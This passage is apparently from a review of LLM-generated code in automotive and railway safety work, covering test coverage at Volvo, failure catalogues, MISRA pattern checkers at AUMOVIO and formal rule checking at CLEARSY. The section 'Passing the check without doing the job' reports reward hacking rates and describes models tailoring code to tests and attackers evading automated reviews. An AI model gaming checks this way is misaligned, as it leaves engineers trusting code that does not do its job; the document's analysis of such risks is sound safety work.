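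The correction prompt makes this worse because it describes the scenarios to the LLM. The model therefore produced version 26 with information about the tests and about which ones its last attempt had failed. It could have found a general solution or just adjusted a few numbers until these seven cases worked. The group was aware of this risk and kept the test descriptions out of the prompts in its companion study.

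The seven tests also have limited coverage. A controller that never changes lane would pass tests 6 and 7, and tests 1 to 3 differ only in speed. None of the seven includes a car approaching quickly from behind in the left lane, which is an obvious danger for a function that swerves left. In the simulator, the car perceives its surroundings perfectly, so a controller can pass even if it would react badly when a sensor briefly fails to detect the car ahead. Even if the seven scenarios were a random sample of real emergencies, and the group had tested just one controller, seven passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 35% (at 95% confidence).

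A simple remedy would have been to write, say, ten more scenarios, with different speeds, gaps and surrounding traffic, and run them only on the version the group had already chosen. The paper reports no such test, although the simulations are quick. The extra scenarios would also have to stay out of later correction prompts, or they would no longer show how the software handles situations it was not corrected against.

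The existing tests are more defensible for the purpose that Nouri and colleagues give, which is to decide which code is worth an engineer's time. The tests can rule out a controller that hits the car in front. Nouri and colleagues list code review, verification and validation as work that remains after the pipeline has finished. The danger is that the engineer who does this work starts with a report that shows seven passes and no failures, and doesn't mention the versions that failed.

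### Interviews at two car makers

The group interviewed experts from two car makers rather than measuring how well engineers review the selected code or whether the pipeline saves them time. The paper gives the number of experts as 11 in some places and 12 in others, and the roles it lists add up to 12: three product owners, three system safety experts, two verification and validation engineers, a manager, a data scientist, a system architect and a programmer. All had worked on automated driving for at least five years.

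In online interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, the interviewees watched a recorded demonstration of generated code, simulations and test reports from several rounds, and could then ask questions. None of them used the tool themselves. Seven rated it "very useful" and the rest "useful". Eight said it would reduce developers' work and free up time for new features. These ratings are weak evidence that the tool is useful, because a recording chosen by its developers doesn't show what it is like to search 40 versions for one that works, or to find a mistake in a version that passed.

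The experts' views on reviewing generated code contradict some published research. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman found in 2022 that people often failed to understand generated code or to judge whether it was correct. Three of the experts, all with experience of reviewing such code, said it was easy to understand. One found it easier than code written by people. None accepted the claim that LLMs make code needlessly complex. Three experts agreed with earlier studies that reviewing and repairing generated code takes a lot of time, but they thought it took no more time than for human code, and perhaps less.

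Both sides could be right. The experts were describing how the code reads, and a readable program can still change lane half a second too late. Three of them also said that whether a reviewer finds a fault depends on the reviewer's knowledge and experience. Experts with an average of 12 years in the field may have little trouble with code that a newcomer could not assess. To settle the matter, someone would have to give the experts faulty controllers and count the faults they found.

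Despite giving high ratings, the experts insisted that people must review and test any code meant for production. One reason was that the LLM lacks information about the wider system in which the function will run, so its code can do what the prompt asks without meeting the intended goal. Another expert stressed that the quality of the feedback is limited by the quality of the scenarios and tests. One suggested adding formal methods, which prove mathematically that code has certain properties. Another proposal was to update the function description after each failed test, which would help when the description is at fault rather than the code.

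All the experts pointed out that people write incorrect and unsafe code too, and they suggested using today's tests and reviews for both human and generated code. This would work well if generated code failed in the same ways as human code.

### A catalogue of failures for reviewers

The companion study suggests that it only partly does. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) asked the same six models to write each of four functions 20 times, which produced 480 uncorrected responses. The pipeline checked whether each program compiled, ran in the simulator and passed every test for its function.

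GPT-4 succeeded in all 20 attempts at the function that brakes above a set speed and 18 at a simple lane change, but only 6 at adaptive cruise control and 1 at the evasive lane change. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at braking but none at cruise control, where a much smaller Mistral model succeeded in 3. A company that chose a model based on easy tasks could therefore choose poorly for hard ones.

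The group then read the failed programs and looked for causes. The result is a catalogue of failure modes, which reviewers can use as a checklist:

| Failure | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| A different strategy from the one requested | The car reverses when it should brake |
| An extra or illegal manoeuvre | The code requests one lane change in two consecutive steps, so the car moves two lanes and leaves the road |
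| A wrong threshold | The safe distance is too short, so the lane change comes too late |
| Misuse of the interface | The code asks for the car's position in the wrong format, although the prompt gave the right one |
| Unnecessary code | The controller contains its own test case, which conflicts with the simulator |
| A missed edge case | The code divides by the difference in speed between two cars, which can be zero |
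| Wrong logic | The code assumes that the first car in a list is the one ahead |

A human programmer might forget to guard against division by zero, but would be unlikely to write code that shifts the car into reverse to slow it down. Reviewers who look only for familiar mistakes may not check for errors like the second.

The catalogue is most useful for failures that a simulation can miss. Misusing the interface usually stops the program at once, so no reviewer needs to see it. Division by zero causes a crash only if two cars reach exactly the same speed during a test. The assumption about the first car in the list may do no harm until a second car appears. A threshold can suit all seven scenarios and still be wrong for another. Nouri and colleagues say that such values need tuning, or must come from standards, regulations or the company's own experts. They gave the models no hints about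 these values to avoid biasing the experiment. They think GPT-4 would succeed more often at the evasive manoeuvre if engineers adjusted the values.

Engineers would normally receive only the best candidates, but the companion study also proposes mixing in some failed versions of the code to see whether reviewers reject them. This would counter automation bias and measure the quality of the reviews. It would also take little extra work, since the pipeline produces far more failures than successes and already identifies what is wrong with many of them. The group has not tested this proposal.

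### Signals that do not exist

In the Volvo experiments, the prompt explained the little information that the controller needed. Software in a real car has to use the right signals out of hundreds, such as door positions, temperatures and wiper settings. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Technical University of Munich, tested how well models choose among them. The models had to write a program that turns off the windscreen wipers when someone opens the bonnet. The program needed just two signals from the Vehicle Signal Specification, a public catalogue of standard names for vehicle signals.

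GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex each attempted the task with three prompts. After each failure, they received the error messages and tried again, up to five attempts in all. With a one-line prompt, all three used signals that aren't in the catalogue, and none produced a working program. Fixing one error sometimes introduced several new ones.

The second prompt added a list of 20 real signals. The models stopped inventing names, but they used a signal ending in "Wiping.System.Mode" instead of the correct one ending in "Wiping.Mode", and again no program worked. The third prompt also supplied a partly written program for the models to complete. GPT-4.1 then succeeded after one correction and GPT-4o after two. Codex never succeeded and eventually replied that the task was impossible with the signals provided, although the other two models had solved it.

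The list of signals replaced an obvious error with one that is harder for a reviewer to notice. A program that requests a nonexistent signal fails as soon as it runs, but one that uses the wrong real signal may run without reporting an error and leave the wipers moving, as some of Codex's versions did. A tired reviewer could easily overlook one extra word in a long signal name, but a test that opens the bonnet and checks the wipers would catch the error every time.

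This is a small study of one task with models that are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. Car makers tend to prefer models that can run on their own computers, but seven smaller models of this kind produced nothing sensible with any of the prompts.

### When the model writes the tests

At Volvo Cars, people supplied the scenarios and pass criteria, so the tests independently checked the model's work. In *Req2Road*, Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues (2026) use LLMs for much of this test design as well. The pipeline, developed at Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, turns written requirements and diagrams into tests that run in a simulator and in a real car.

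The example system detects a child left alone in a parked car and alerts the driver. If nobody responds, it sounds the horn, adjusts the air conditioning and finally calls the emergency services. GPT-5 converts each requirement into a scenario written in short "Given, When, Then" sentences, which both people and software can read. Other models match the scenario to vehicle signals and write the test program. In the real car, the team used a dummy that played recordings of a crying baby, and the generated test triggered the air conditioning as intended.

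Of the 36 requirements, 32 (89%) became executable scenarios without any changes. Most of the problems came from vague edge cases and from requirements that used "or" without listing all the options. But people still had plenty to do:

- Before the experiment, they removed duplicates and inconsistent wording from the requirements.
- They read every generated scenario to check its meaning, which took 1 to 5 minutes per requirement.
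- They checked the choice of signals, which took 1 to 3 minutes per scenario.
- They adapted the test code and checked that it looked for the right result, which took 5 to 20 minutes per scenario.
- They wrote the software under test by hand, covering only the part needed for the air-conditioning scenario.

Reading the scenarios for all 36 requirements would take between 36 minutes and three hours at these rates. The reviewers also need to understand child detection, signal names and test programming. Zyberaj and colleagues did not time engineers writing the same tests without an LLM, so the time saved by the pipeline is unknown. They say human approval should be mandatory for tests that influence a decision to release a product.

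Some of this work exists because the models were unreliable on larger problems. GPT-4o-mini found only two of the four required signals in the full catalogue of 982, but all four in a shortlist of 16. When the team asked for one test program that covered three requirements, GPT-5 failed in every attempt, while the older GPT-4.1 succeeded at least once in three. Splitting the work into smaller pieces improves the models' results but gives people more to check.

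The most important manual step is checking what each test treats as a correct result. The 89% figure measures whether scenarios run, and a test can run without being able to detect a fault. If a requirement gives the driver five minutes to respond, a generated test might check that the alarm eventually sounds but not when. A system that waited 20 minutes would then pass. Zyberaj and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to plant faults in the system, such as shifted timings and missing alarm stages, to see how many the generated tests detect.

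## A checking tool that developers run themselves at AUMOVIO

At Volvo Cars, a script started every simulation, and the engineer saw the results at the end. At the car supplier AUMOVIO, developers can start the coding assistant's automatic check themselves, on any code they choose. A team from AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services published a paper on the assistant, *Generation and Verification*, in October 2026. It deals with C and C++ code from production projects rather than early sketches in Python. The check analyses the code without running it, so it can find risky programming but can't show whether the car would behave correctly.

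### Three tools and a long prompt

The assistant works in the developer's code editor and has three tools. The generate tool writes the body of a function, the edit tool changes existing code, and the verify tool checks code against a set of programming rules. A general-purpose model in the editor usually picks the tool for each request, but developers can also run verify directly.

AUMOVIO's developers describe each function in a comment that cites its requirements by number. A program looks up the text of those requirements in a separate database and copies it into the prompt. It also adds any diagram of the intended behaviour, descriptions of other functions that the code may call, and the programming rules with good and bad examples. The model can then use the limits stated in the requirements instead of made-up ones, and a reviewer can trace the draft back to the requirements.

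In the paper's example, an ASIL D function checks engine data. One requirement sets a range of 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute during normal operation. Another says that the engine control unit must trigger protective measures when the coolant is hotter than 110°C. The sample solution reports an error if either value is outside its limits. It doesn't trigger protective measures or check whether the engine is still starting up, when its speed is below 800 revolutions per minute. Other parts of the program may well handle both. To find out, a reviewer would have to read the code that calls this function, which the prompt doesn't include.

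The team compared two ways of adapting a model to this work. Prompt engineering leaves the model unchanged and supplies all the task information in the prompt. Fine-tuning uses the same prompt, but the model is first trained on functions that AUMOVIO's engineers wrote. The team collected more than 6,000 such functions and set some aside for testing. It kept only functions with comments complete enough to specify what the code should do, so the results may not carry over to poorly documented code.

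### What the rules cover

Many of AUMOVIO's rules draw on MISRA C, a set of guidelines that began in the car industry. C lets programmers do unsafe things, such as reading memory that holds no valid data, and MISRA C restricts them to a safer part of the language. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) explains that the guidelines consist of directives and rules. Checking a directive may require information from outside the code, such as how the code relates to its requirements. Rules should be checkable from the code alone, although analysis tools can check only some of them.

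Developers must follow mandatory guidelines without exception. They can depart from required guidelines if they justify it, and advisory ones are recommended practice. LDRA's *MISRA C Training* (2025) counts 223 guidelines in the 2025 edition, of which 22 are mandatory and 153 required.

The other main influence is AUTOSAR, a standard structure for car software. It divides the software into layers so that, for example, the code for a driving function doesn't control the hardware directly.

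MISRA has long made allowances for conventional code generators and publishes permits that make it easier for their output to comply. Rozenau (2025) writes in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* that MISRA holds LLM-generated code to the same standard as handwritten code, because LLMs lack the predictability of conventional generators. Rozenau's employer, Parasoft, sells tools for checking MISRA compliance.

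A model can break the rules even when it is asked to follow them. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for a short C++ program that complied fully with MISRA C++. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long and contained between 13 and 67 violations. DeepSeek's had the fewest, but it didn't compile. Of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program, 12 came from a single line of test data. The number of violations is therefore only a rough guide to quality, even when a commercial analysis tool counts them.

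Those models are now old, and better instructions also help. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested four models on 26 C++ tasks with condensed versions of the rule texts and checked the results against the complete MISRA C++ rules.

AUMOVIO's checkers are much simpler. They are regular expressions, which search text for patterns. For C, they cover 57 coding rules, on matters such as memory access and error handling, and 37 architecture rules. For C++, they cover 107 coding rules and 30 architecture rules. A pattern search can find a function that uses a memory address without testing it first, but it can't trace that address back through the rest of the program. The team left out every rule that needs this kind of analysis, and it warns that the remaining checkers can still miss violations and raise false alarms. It says that production use requires established analysis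 tools. Passing verify therefore doesn't prove that code complies with MISRA.

### Who should start the check

In most coding assistants, the model determines when a check runs. *Generation and Verification* gives two reasons for letting developers start checks too. The first, in the introduction, is that a model can skip a check. A later passage treats this as less important and argues instead that the model that wrote the code is poorly placed to judge whether the code needs scrutiny. Safety-critical industries usually deal with this problem through independence, meaning that someone other than the author controls the check.

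The second reason is the better one, because a company can prevent skipped checks without involving developers. *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes a pipeline for adaptive cruise control software that puts every draft through a compiler, a static analysis tool and a set of unit tests. The pipeline sends errors back to the model until the draft passes, then tries the software in a simulator. But a fixed sequence of checks can't determine which code deserves a closer look, because that depends on what the code does in the car, which an engineer is more likely to know.

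Developers can skip a check too, especially before a deadline. IAR, which sells tools for embedded software, describes MISRA compliance as a gate on everything that enters the codebase, whoever wrote it. The two approaches work well together because an automatic gate stops unchecked code from getting in, while verify lets developers find problems before their code reaches the gate.

Kirchner and Knoll also tell the model less than the AUMOVIO team does. They withhold the details of failed unit tests so that the model can't tailor its code to individual tests, which was a risk at Volvo Cars. AUMOVIO's prompts contain all the rules from the start. Both choices make sense, since a programming rule, unlike a test, applies everywhere, and a model can know it without harm. But AUMOVIO's checkers only approximate the rules, so code can match the checkers' patterns without being any safer.

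### Why shipped code scored worse

To compare the models with people, the team used 822 functions that it had kept out of training, 574 in C and 248 in C++. AUMOVIO's engineers had written the originals before the assistant existed. The models wrote their own versions, and the checkers counted the violations in each. The table gives the average number per function, with the time the models took to answer:

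| | C coding | C architecture | C++ coding | C++ architecture | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, prompt engineering | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 | 110 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 | 94 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt engineering | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 | 29 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompt engineering | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 | 15 |
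| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 | – |

The engineers' C functions averaged 2.45 coding violations, more than any model's and twice the best model's 1.22. The team rejects the conclusion that the models write safer C than the engineers, whose code is already in cars.

A pointer is a variable that holds the memory address of some data. A null pointer leads to no data, and a program that tries to use it can crash. Suppose one function receives a pointer to the latest engine data, makes sure it isn't null, and passes it to three other functions, which check the engine's speed, temperature and oil pressure. An engineer who knows this doesn't need to test the pointer again in those three functions. A model that writes one function at a time, without the caller's code, adds a null check to each. The checkers count three violations for the engineer and none for the model, yet the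 two programs behave identically because the pointer is never null when the three functions run.

The extra checks take up memory, which is scarce on the small computers in cars, and make it harder to calculate the longest time that a function could take. They can still be useful. If somebody later called the temperature function from another part of the program and forgot to test the pointer, the local check would prevent a crash, and some companies may want that protection. But the checkers can't distinguish a useful check from a redundant one. They also don't test whether the function does its job. If a model set the upper limit for engine speed to 8,000 instead of 6,000, its score wouldn't change.

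Generated functions also tended to have a single exit point, which improved their checker results too. Rozenau reports that the 2025 edition of MISRA C made the single-exit rule optional, since it dates from a time when programs could jump anywhere. Qt, another tool vendor, notes that standards such as ISO 26262 still encourage similar practices, so some projects may have to keep the rule. The engine function the team uses as an example of good production code has more than one exit.

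In C++, by contrast, the engineers averaged 0.84 coding violations, fewer than any model. The team suggests that the C++ rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, which its engineers follow routinely and a model can't easily pick up from a prompt. AUMOVIO's engineers ranked last in one language and first in the other, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on the choice of rules.

The null-check explanation is convincing, but it comes from inspecting the outputs, and the paper doesn't report how many of the violations were missing null checks. The engineers averaged only 1.23 more violations per function than the best model, so leaving out just over one redundant check per function would explain the whole gap. The models also had a separate advantage, because their prompts contained the rules on which the team later scored them. Withholding some rules from the prompts and scoring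 the models on those would have shown whether they write careful code in general or just follow the rules they are given.

The team reports no results from compiling or testing the generated functions, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. An empty function might score better than the output of every model in the table, because it contains no unsafe memory access.

### Nine developers over two weeks

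Nine AUMOVIO developers tried the assistant for two weeks on their own production work and then filled in a survey. They were volunteers from teams already due to try AI assistance, so they may have been keener on it than their colleagues.

They rated their experience at 3.89 out of 5 on average and their willingness to recommend the assistant at 4.00. Their average rating for productivity was 4.67 on a seven-point scale, not far above the midpoint of 4. Four of the nine used the assistant daily and four rarely, which the averages don't show. The paper doesn't explain this difference. Those who rarely used the assistant may have disliked it or had little suitable work in those two weeks.

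When the survey asked how often the output conformed to the rules, one developer answered "always", five "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never". The team contrasts this caution with the models' scores, which it describes as equal to or better than those of human code. That is true for C, but every model did worse than the engineers at C++ coding. Some of the developers may have noticed real violations. The team didn't record how much generated code the developers committed or how much they changed it first, so the survey doesn't show how they acted on their doubts.

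The paper's first conclusion is that verify was the most-used tool. The developers could name more than one tool, and four named verify, three named generate and three named edit. The team says that with nine respondents only large gaps are informative, but verify led by a single selection. If one developer had picked generate instead of verify, generate would have come first. The answers also rely on memory, as the team collected no usage data.

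Another answer better supports having a separate checking tool. Developers also ran verify on human-written code, which they couldn't have done if the check were only a hidden step in code generation. The paper doesn't report how many developers did this or what they found.

The checkers found an average of 4.65 violations per C function in code that AUMOVIO had already shipped, counting both sets of rules. If verify flags old code at the same rate, a file with 20 functions would produce 93 warnings, and many could report a check as missing when it exists elsewhere in the program. Developers might learn to ignore the warnings, including the few that matter. They might also add needless checks to clear the list, as the models did.

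### Waiting for an answer

Of the eight developers who stated a preference, six chose prompt engineering over fine-tuning, probably because it was faster. The commercial models that the pilot offered with prompt engineering answered in about 15 to 29 seconds, while the fine-tuned models took 85 to 94 seconds. Because the two modes also used different models, the survey can't prove that speed was the reason, but the developers' comments also suggested it was.

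A developer who asks for 20 drafts a day would wait about 5 minutes in total for Nova Pro and 37 minutes for the slowest option, Qwen3 32B with prompt engineering. The interruptions may matter more than the total. During a wait of nearly two minutes, people turn to other work and then have to remember what they were checking. Rejecting a draft also means waiting again, so a developer who has doubts about a function may decide that the first version is probably fine instead of asking for another.

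The slowest option also had the fewest violations in C. A company that chose its model by score alone could therefore end up with an assistant whose delays discourage careful use. The team ran the models on different servers, and faster hardware would shorten the waits, so this trade-off between speed and violations isn't inevitable. The team suggests using fast models for interactive editing and slower ones for long functions.

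Fast answers don't guarantee careful use, since they also make it easy to accept one draft after another. The pilot couldn't show which effect was stronger. The paper gives no response time for verify itself. A pattern search should be almost instant, but a more thorough analysis would take longer, so developers might run it less often.

### Passing the check without doing the job

The team warns that the pattern checks can give false confidence, because code can pass them and still do the wrong thing or take too long to run. Ordinary software tests can mislead in the same way. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), two doctoral students had to inspect generated code for open-source projects by hand, because some of it passed all the tests without containing the required fix or feature when nobody had added a test for that change.

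AUMOVIO's models had rules in their prompts and wrote code to match, so they probably didn't exploit the checkers deliberately. But some AI agents do cheat on a task to pass an automatic check, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Current models differ widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. If a company replaces the model behind its coding assistant, a passed check may no longer mean what it did.

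Repeated attempts increase the risk. In AUMOVIO's assistant, the model in the editor can also run verify, so it could keep changing the code until the warnings stop. The team cites a 2026 study by Mitropoulos and colleagues of automated security reviews, in which an attacker practised on a copy of the review system before submitting a change. The attack succeeded in every case tested, because the attacker could try many times and the reviewer had only one chance to detect the attack. The AUMOVIO team hasn't tested whether anyone could trick its assistant into evading the checkers.

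A check can also fail without any cheating if the model that writes the code and the checker have the same blind spots. Suppose a checking model catches 90% of the faults in code that people write. If generated code had the same kinds of faults, only one in ten would get through. But a checker from the same family as the model that wrote the code may have learned the same mistaken assumptions, and it could then miss most of the faults they cause. The team therefore kept the checker independent of the model that generates code, and says the assistant would need the same separation if it also wrote tests.

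This separation is useful because a model's misunderstandings can't carry over to regular expressions, but it is incomplete because the prompts and the checkers use the same list of rules. If AUMOVIO's engineers left an important rule off the list, the model would not be told to follow it and `verify` would give no warning.

The team wants qualified engineers to review everything the assistant produces. It also recommends logging the prompt, the model version and the check results, which would help investigators if a fault was found later. The reviewing engineer adds most by using evidence that was not available to the model or the checkers. For the engine function, that means reading the code that calls it and finding out what the car does when the coolant goes above 110°C.

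## Formal checks before human review of railway data and vehicle code

Unlike AUMOVIO's pattern checks, a formal check can show whether code meets its requirements, provided that someone has first stated those requirements mathematically. A program called a solver or prover then works out whether the data or code satisfy that statement in every case it covers, and engineers review the rest. The French company CLEARSY checks railway data this way, and researchers at the Swedish truck maker Scania have applied the same idea to code written by LLMs.

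### How wrong data can endanger a train

The European Train Control System (ETCS) calculates how fast a train may go and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Its onboard computer gets much of its information from balises, transponders on the track that send a short message with distances, gradients and speed limits when a train passes over them. If one of these values is wrong, the computer can work as designed and still brake too late.

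A train that travels at 160 km/h and can slow by 0.7 m/s² on level track needs about 1,410 metres to stop. On a slope that drops 10 metres per kilometre, gravity reduces the braking to about 0.6 m/s², and the train needs about 1,640 metres. If the data record the slope as level, and the system has no safety margin, the train stops about 230 metres too far along the track. Belgium's rail infrastructure manager, Infrabel, therefore requires gradients in its ETCS data to be accurate to within one metre per kilometre and positions to within 50 centimetres, with fewer than one undetected error in 100 million.

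In December 2019 a French high-speed train running under ETCS took a set of points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, report that accident investigators responded by recommending that assessments of ETCS data validation make explicit use of verification, testing and formal proof tools.

People once did all of this checking by hand. According to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), they usually needed more than six months to check 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules, and the data kept changing as they worked. In 2003, engineers began writing the rules in mathematical form so that a computer could apply them. The checking then took minutes, not counting the time to write the rules. Most rules fit on a page, but some run to ten pages.

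The method is now routine. CLEARSY (2025) describes more than 260 checks that engineers can rerun on every new version of the data for Paris metro line 6, as part of an independent second review. LLMs have recently become able to draft the rules.

### The five-metre rule

ETCS has published specifications called Subsets, and a clause in one of them governs the distance between balises in the same group. CLEARSY's rule sets the minimum at five metres. It is written in the mathematical language of B, which consists of set theory, logic and arithmetic. In more familiar notation, the rule is roughly:

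For all balises b₁ and b₂: if group(b₁) = group(b₂), edge(b₁) = edge(b₂) and b₁ comes before b₂, then |position(b₂) − position(b₁)| ≥ 500.

An edge is a stretch of track between two points on the network map, and a balise's position is its distance from the start of the edge. The minimum is 500 because the solver multiplies all distances by 100. The condition that b₁ comes before b₂ stops the solver from checking each pair twice.

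If a group has balises at 120.00, 124.80 and 130.50 metres, the solver forms three pairs, with distances of 480, 570 and 1,050 centimetres. The first pair breaks the rule, and the solver returns it as a counterexample, so the engineer knows where to look. The check takes about seven seconds on a demonstration database. If the solver finds no counterexample, the rule holds for every pair it covers, whereas a person checking by hand might have looked at only a sample.

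That result is reliable only if the rule is correct. If the author wrote 5 instead of 500 for a five-metre minimum, the rule would require only five centimetres and almost any track would pass. Early drafts of CLEARSY's distance rules contained unscaled values like this. If the author defined "comes before" as having a strictly smaller position, two balises recorded at the same spot would not form a pair, and the solver would miss the worst possible violation, a distance of zero.

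The existing rule also has a gap, because it compares only balises on the same edge. Two balises in one group could stand on either side of the boundary between two edges, each one metre from it, and the solver would not compare them. Lecomte and Germain list checks across edges among the rules that CLEARSY still has to write.

The solver can't detect such mistakes because it has no information about the author's intent. CLEARSY's *Documentation & Certification* page gives a sample rule that balises must be *less* than two metres apart. This is presumably a simplified illustration, but the solver would enforce it just as strictly, and no group of two or more balises on one edge could satisfy both rules. Reviewers therefore have to concentrate on the rules rather than on each item of data. This is worthwhile because a company can reuse a rule on every new line, but any mistake in the rule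 then affects every line too.

### Claude as the author of the rules

CLEARSY's project, which it calls ValidAItion, connects the solver to a simulator that the company uses for training and testing. Lecomte and Germain described its progress in July 2026. The pipeline works as follows:

1. Anthropic's model Claude reads the Subsets and the simulator's database through a limited set of logged tools, and drafts the rules. It also helped to write the software that converts the simulator's data for the solver.
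2. The solver runs the rules on the converted data. Drafts with the wrong data types, for example, fail at this stage.
3. Engineers compare the drafts with the original specifications and accept them or send them back.
4. For each accepted rule, the solver reports a pass, a violation or nothing to check. Engineers examine the violations before anyone acts on them.

Claude can also write new scenarios, which the simulator loads or rejects. Lecomte and Germain summarise the approach as "AI proposes, the formal oracle disposes, the human confirms". That summary fits scenarios better than rules. The solver can check trackside data proposed by Claude against rules. If Claude proposes a rule, the solver can find a wrong data type but has nothing to compare the meaning with, so the engineer is the only check on whether the rule is right.

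The paper documents one rejection in detail. Claude wrote a scenario that looked correct, but the simulator rejected it because Claude had skipped the step that calculates two "fingerprints", short codes required in each file. The incident is weak evidence that the pipeline keeps out unsafe data, because the error had nothing to do with whether the scenario was safe. The simulator might have loaded a dangerous scenario that had the right codes.

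Some of Claude's drafts also confused a balise's position along its edge with its position on the whole track, and some versions of the distance rule covered more than they should. Lecomte and Germain say that the software or a reviewer caught these mistakes, but they don't say how many each caught.

### Eight targets for human review

CLEARSY already required an engineer other than the author to review rules and input data. Lecomte and Germain extend this practice to Claude's work and set out eight review targets:

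| What people review | Reviewer | Reference | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The list linking each clause to its rules | Signalling engineer and B specialist | The Subsets | A clause is missing or misread, or a rule covers more than its clause |
| 2. Draft rules | B specialist | The clause and the project's style guide | The rule is too broad or too narrow, or has a wrong type or unit |
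| 3. Definitions that look up or combine data for the rules | B specialist | The data schema and project conventions | Wrong number of inputs, wrong type, or confusion between the two kinds of position |
| 4. Small calculations that support the rules | B specialist | The solver's documentation | A loop runs once too often or too few times, a number grows too large, or the calculation has side effects |
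| 5. Data files from the simulator | Signalling engineer | CLEARSY's catalogue of demonstration scenarios | Unknown origin, customer data or missing fingerprints |
| 6. Converted data | Engineer responsible for the converter | The original file and the converter's design documents | The conversion changed the content or gave it the wrong type |
| 7. Scenarios written by Claude | Signalling engineer | The simulator | The simulator refuses the scenario, or it behaves oddly when run |
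| 8. Counterexamples | B specialist and signalling engineer | The rule and its clause | The rule is at fault rather than the data, the location is unclear, or no fix can be worked out |

The first target matters most because it is the only one designed to find a missing rule. The sixth matters more than it may seem because, if the converter lost a balise, the solver would check only the remaining ones and could report a pass. The solver is certified for checking software at the highest railway safety level, but the converter has no certificate.

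The last target covers counterexamples but not passes, which are where the dangerous mistakes would be. An engineer who investigates a false alarm from an overly strict rule will find the fault in the rule, but a pass from an overly loose rule gives nobody a reason to look again. According to the paper, people assess every verdict before an engineering action follows, but a pass usually leads to no action. CLEARSY could reduce this risk by having an engineer recheck a sample of passes by hand.

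The requirement for a separate reviewer also needs redefining when Claude writes the draft. An engineer who spent an afternoon prompting Claude towards a rule is not the rule's author in the usual sense, but has probably come to share the assumptions behind it.

### What the solver has checked so far

With Claude's help, the team extracted 147 rules from four Subsets. Only 43 of them, which concern track geometry, can be checked from the converted data. Another 45 require fully decoding the balises' messages, 30 need a simulation of the onboard computer, 19 concern operating procedures, and 10 concern the encoding of individual bits. By July 2026 the team had written 22 of the 43 geometry rules, or 15% of the 147. It had also written 60 rules of its own on engineering practice and consistency, for a total of 82.

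Publishing these figures is good practice, because without them a report that 82 rules had passed would sound comprehensive. But Claude also helped compile the catalogue, so a clause that both it and the reviewers missed would not be listed even as a gap.

The main test checked 42 rules against a dataset in which the team had planted faults, and took about five minutes. The solver reported 28 passes, 7 violations and 7 rules with nothing to check, such as a limit on the length of signalling loops when the track had no loops. It is useful to report these last 7 separately because counting them as passes would make the data look better tested than they were.

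Each of the seven violations matched a planted fault. The paper does not give the total number of planted faults, so the share the solver found is unknown. The 28 passes are also hard to interpret, because only seven of the rules have been shown to detect anything, and a rule that could never fail would also pass.

The team could fix this by planting at least one fault for every rule. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a similar test of formal specifications for Java programs, in which a tool plants small faults in the code and counts how many of the faulty versions fail verification. According to the paper, this score is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to improving a specification. CLEARSY would have the simpler aim of finding the rules that never fail.

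Lecomte and Germain plan to report the results of the human review in a follow-up paper, including how many drafts the reviewers accepted, rejected and reworked for each of the eight targets, how long this took and what the most common problems were. That paper does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so the published evidence includes a procedure for human review but no results. The planned counts would not show which errors the reviewers missed, unless the team also included some rules it knew were wrong without telling the reviewers.

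The results will matter more when CLEARSY applies the method to customers' data, which requires a model that runs on private computers. Such models are weaker than the best hosted ones. Lecomte and Germain argue that the solver partly compensates, because it catches plausible mistakes whichever model made them. This is true of bad data, but a weaker model would probably also write more bad rules, which the solver can't judge and which would all go to the reviewers.

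CLEARSY next plans to let signalling engineers ask an LLM to change the data. The solver would rerun the affected rules before accepting a change, and a log would record each proposal with its verdict, partly to support the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires. If an engineer asked the model to resolve the violation between the balises at 120.00 and 124.80 metres, however, the model could change the second figure to 125.00. The solver would accept this even if nobody had moved the balise, so someone would still have to compare the data with the track.

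### Proving that vehicle code meets its requirements

At Scania the LLM writes the code, while people write the specification. Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024), in *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, give an example from a truck's brake lights. The general requirement is that a brake light request must turn on the lights. A more detailed one states when the lights should be available, and engineers translated it by hand into a formula. Slightly simplified, it reads:

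(state = normal or state = limited emergency) and voltage ≠ low ⇒ brake lights = enabled

The arrow means "implies", so the formula applies only when the conditions on the left are true. A program that always enabled the lights, even at low voltage, would satisfy it. If this behaviour is wrong, another of the module's 17 formal requirements has to rule it out.

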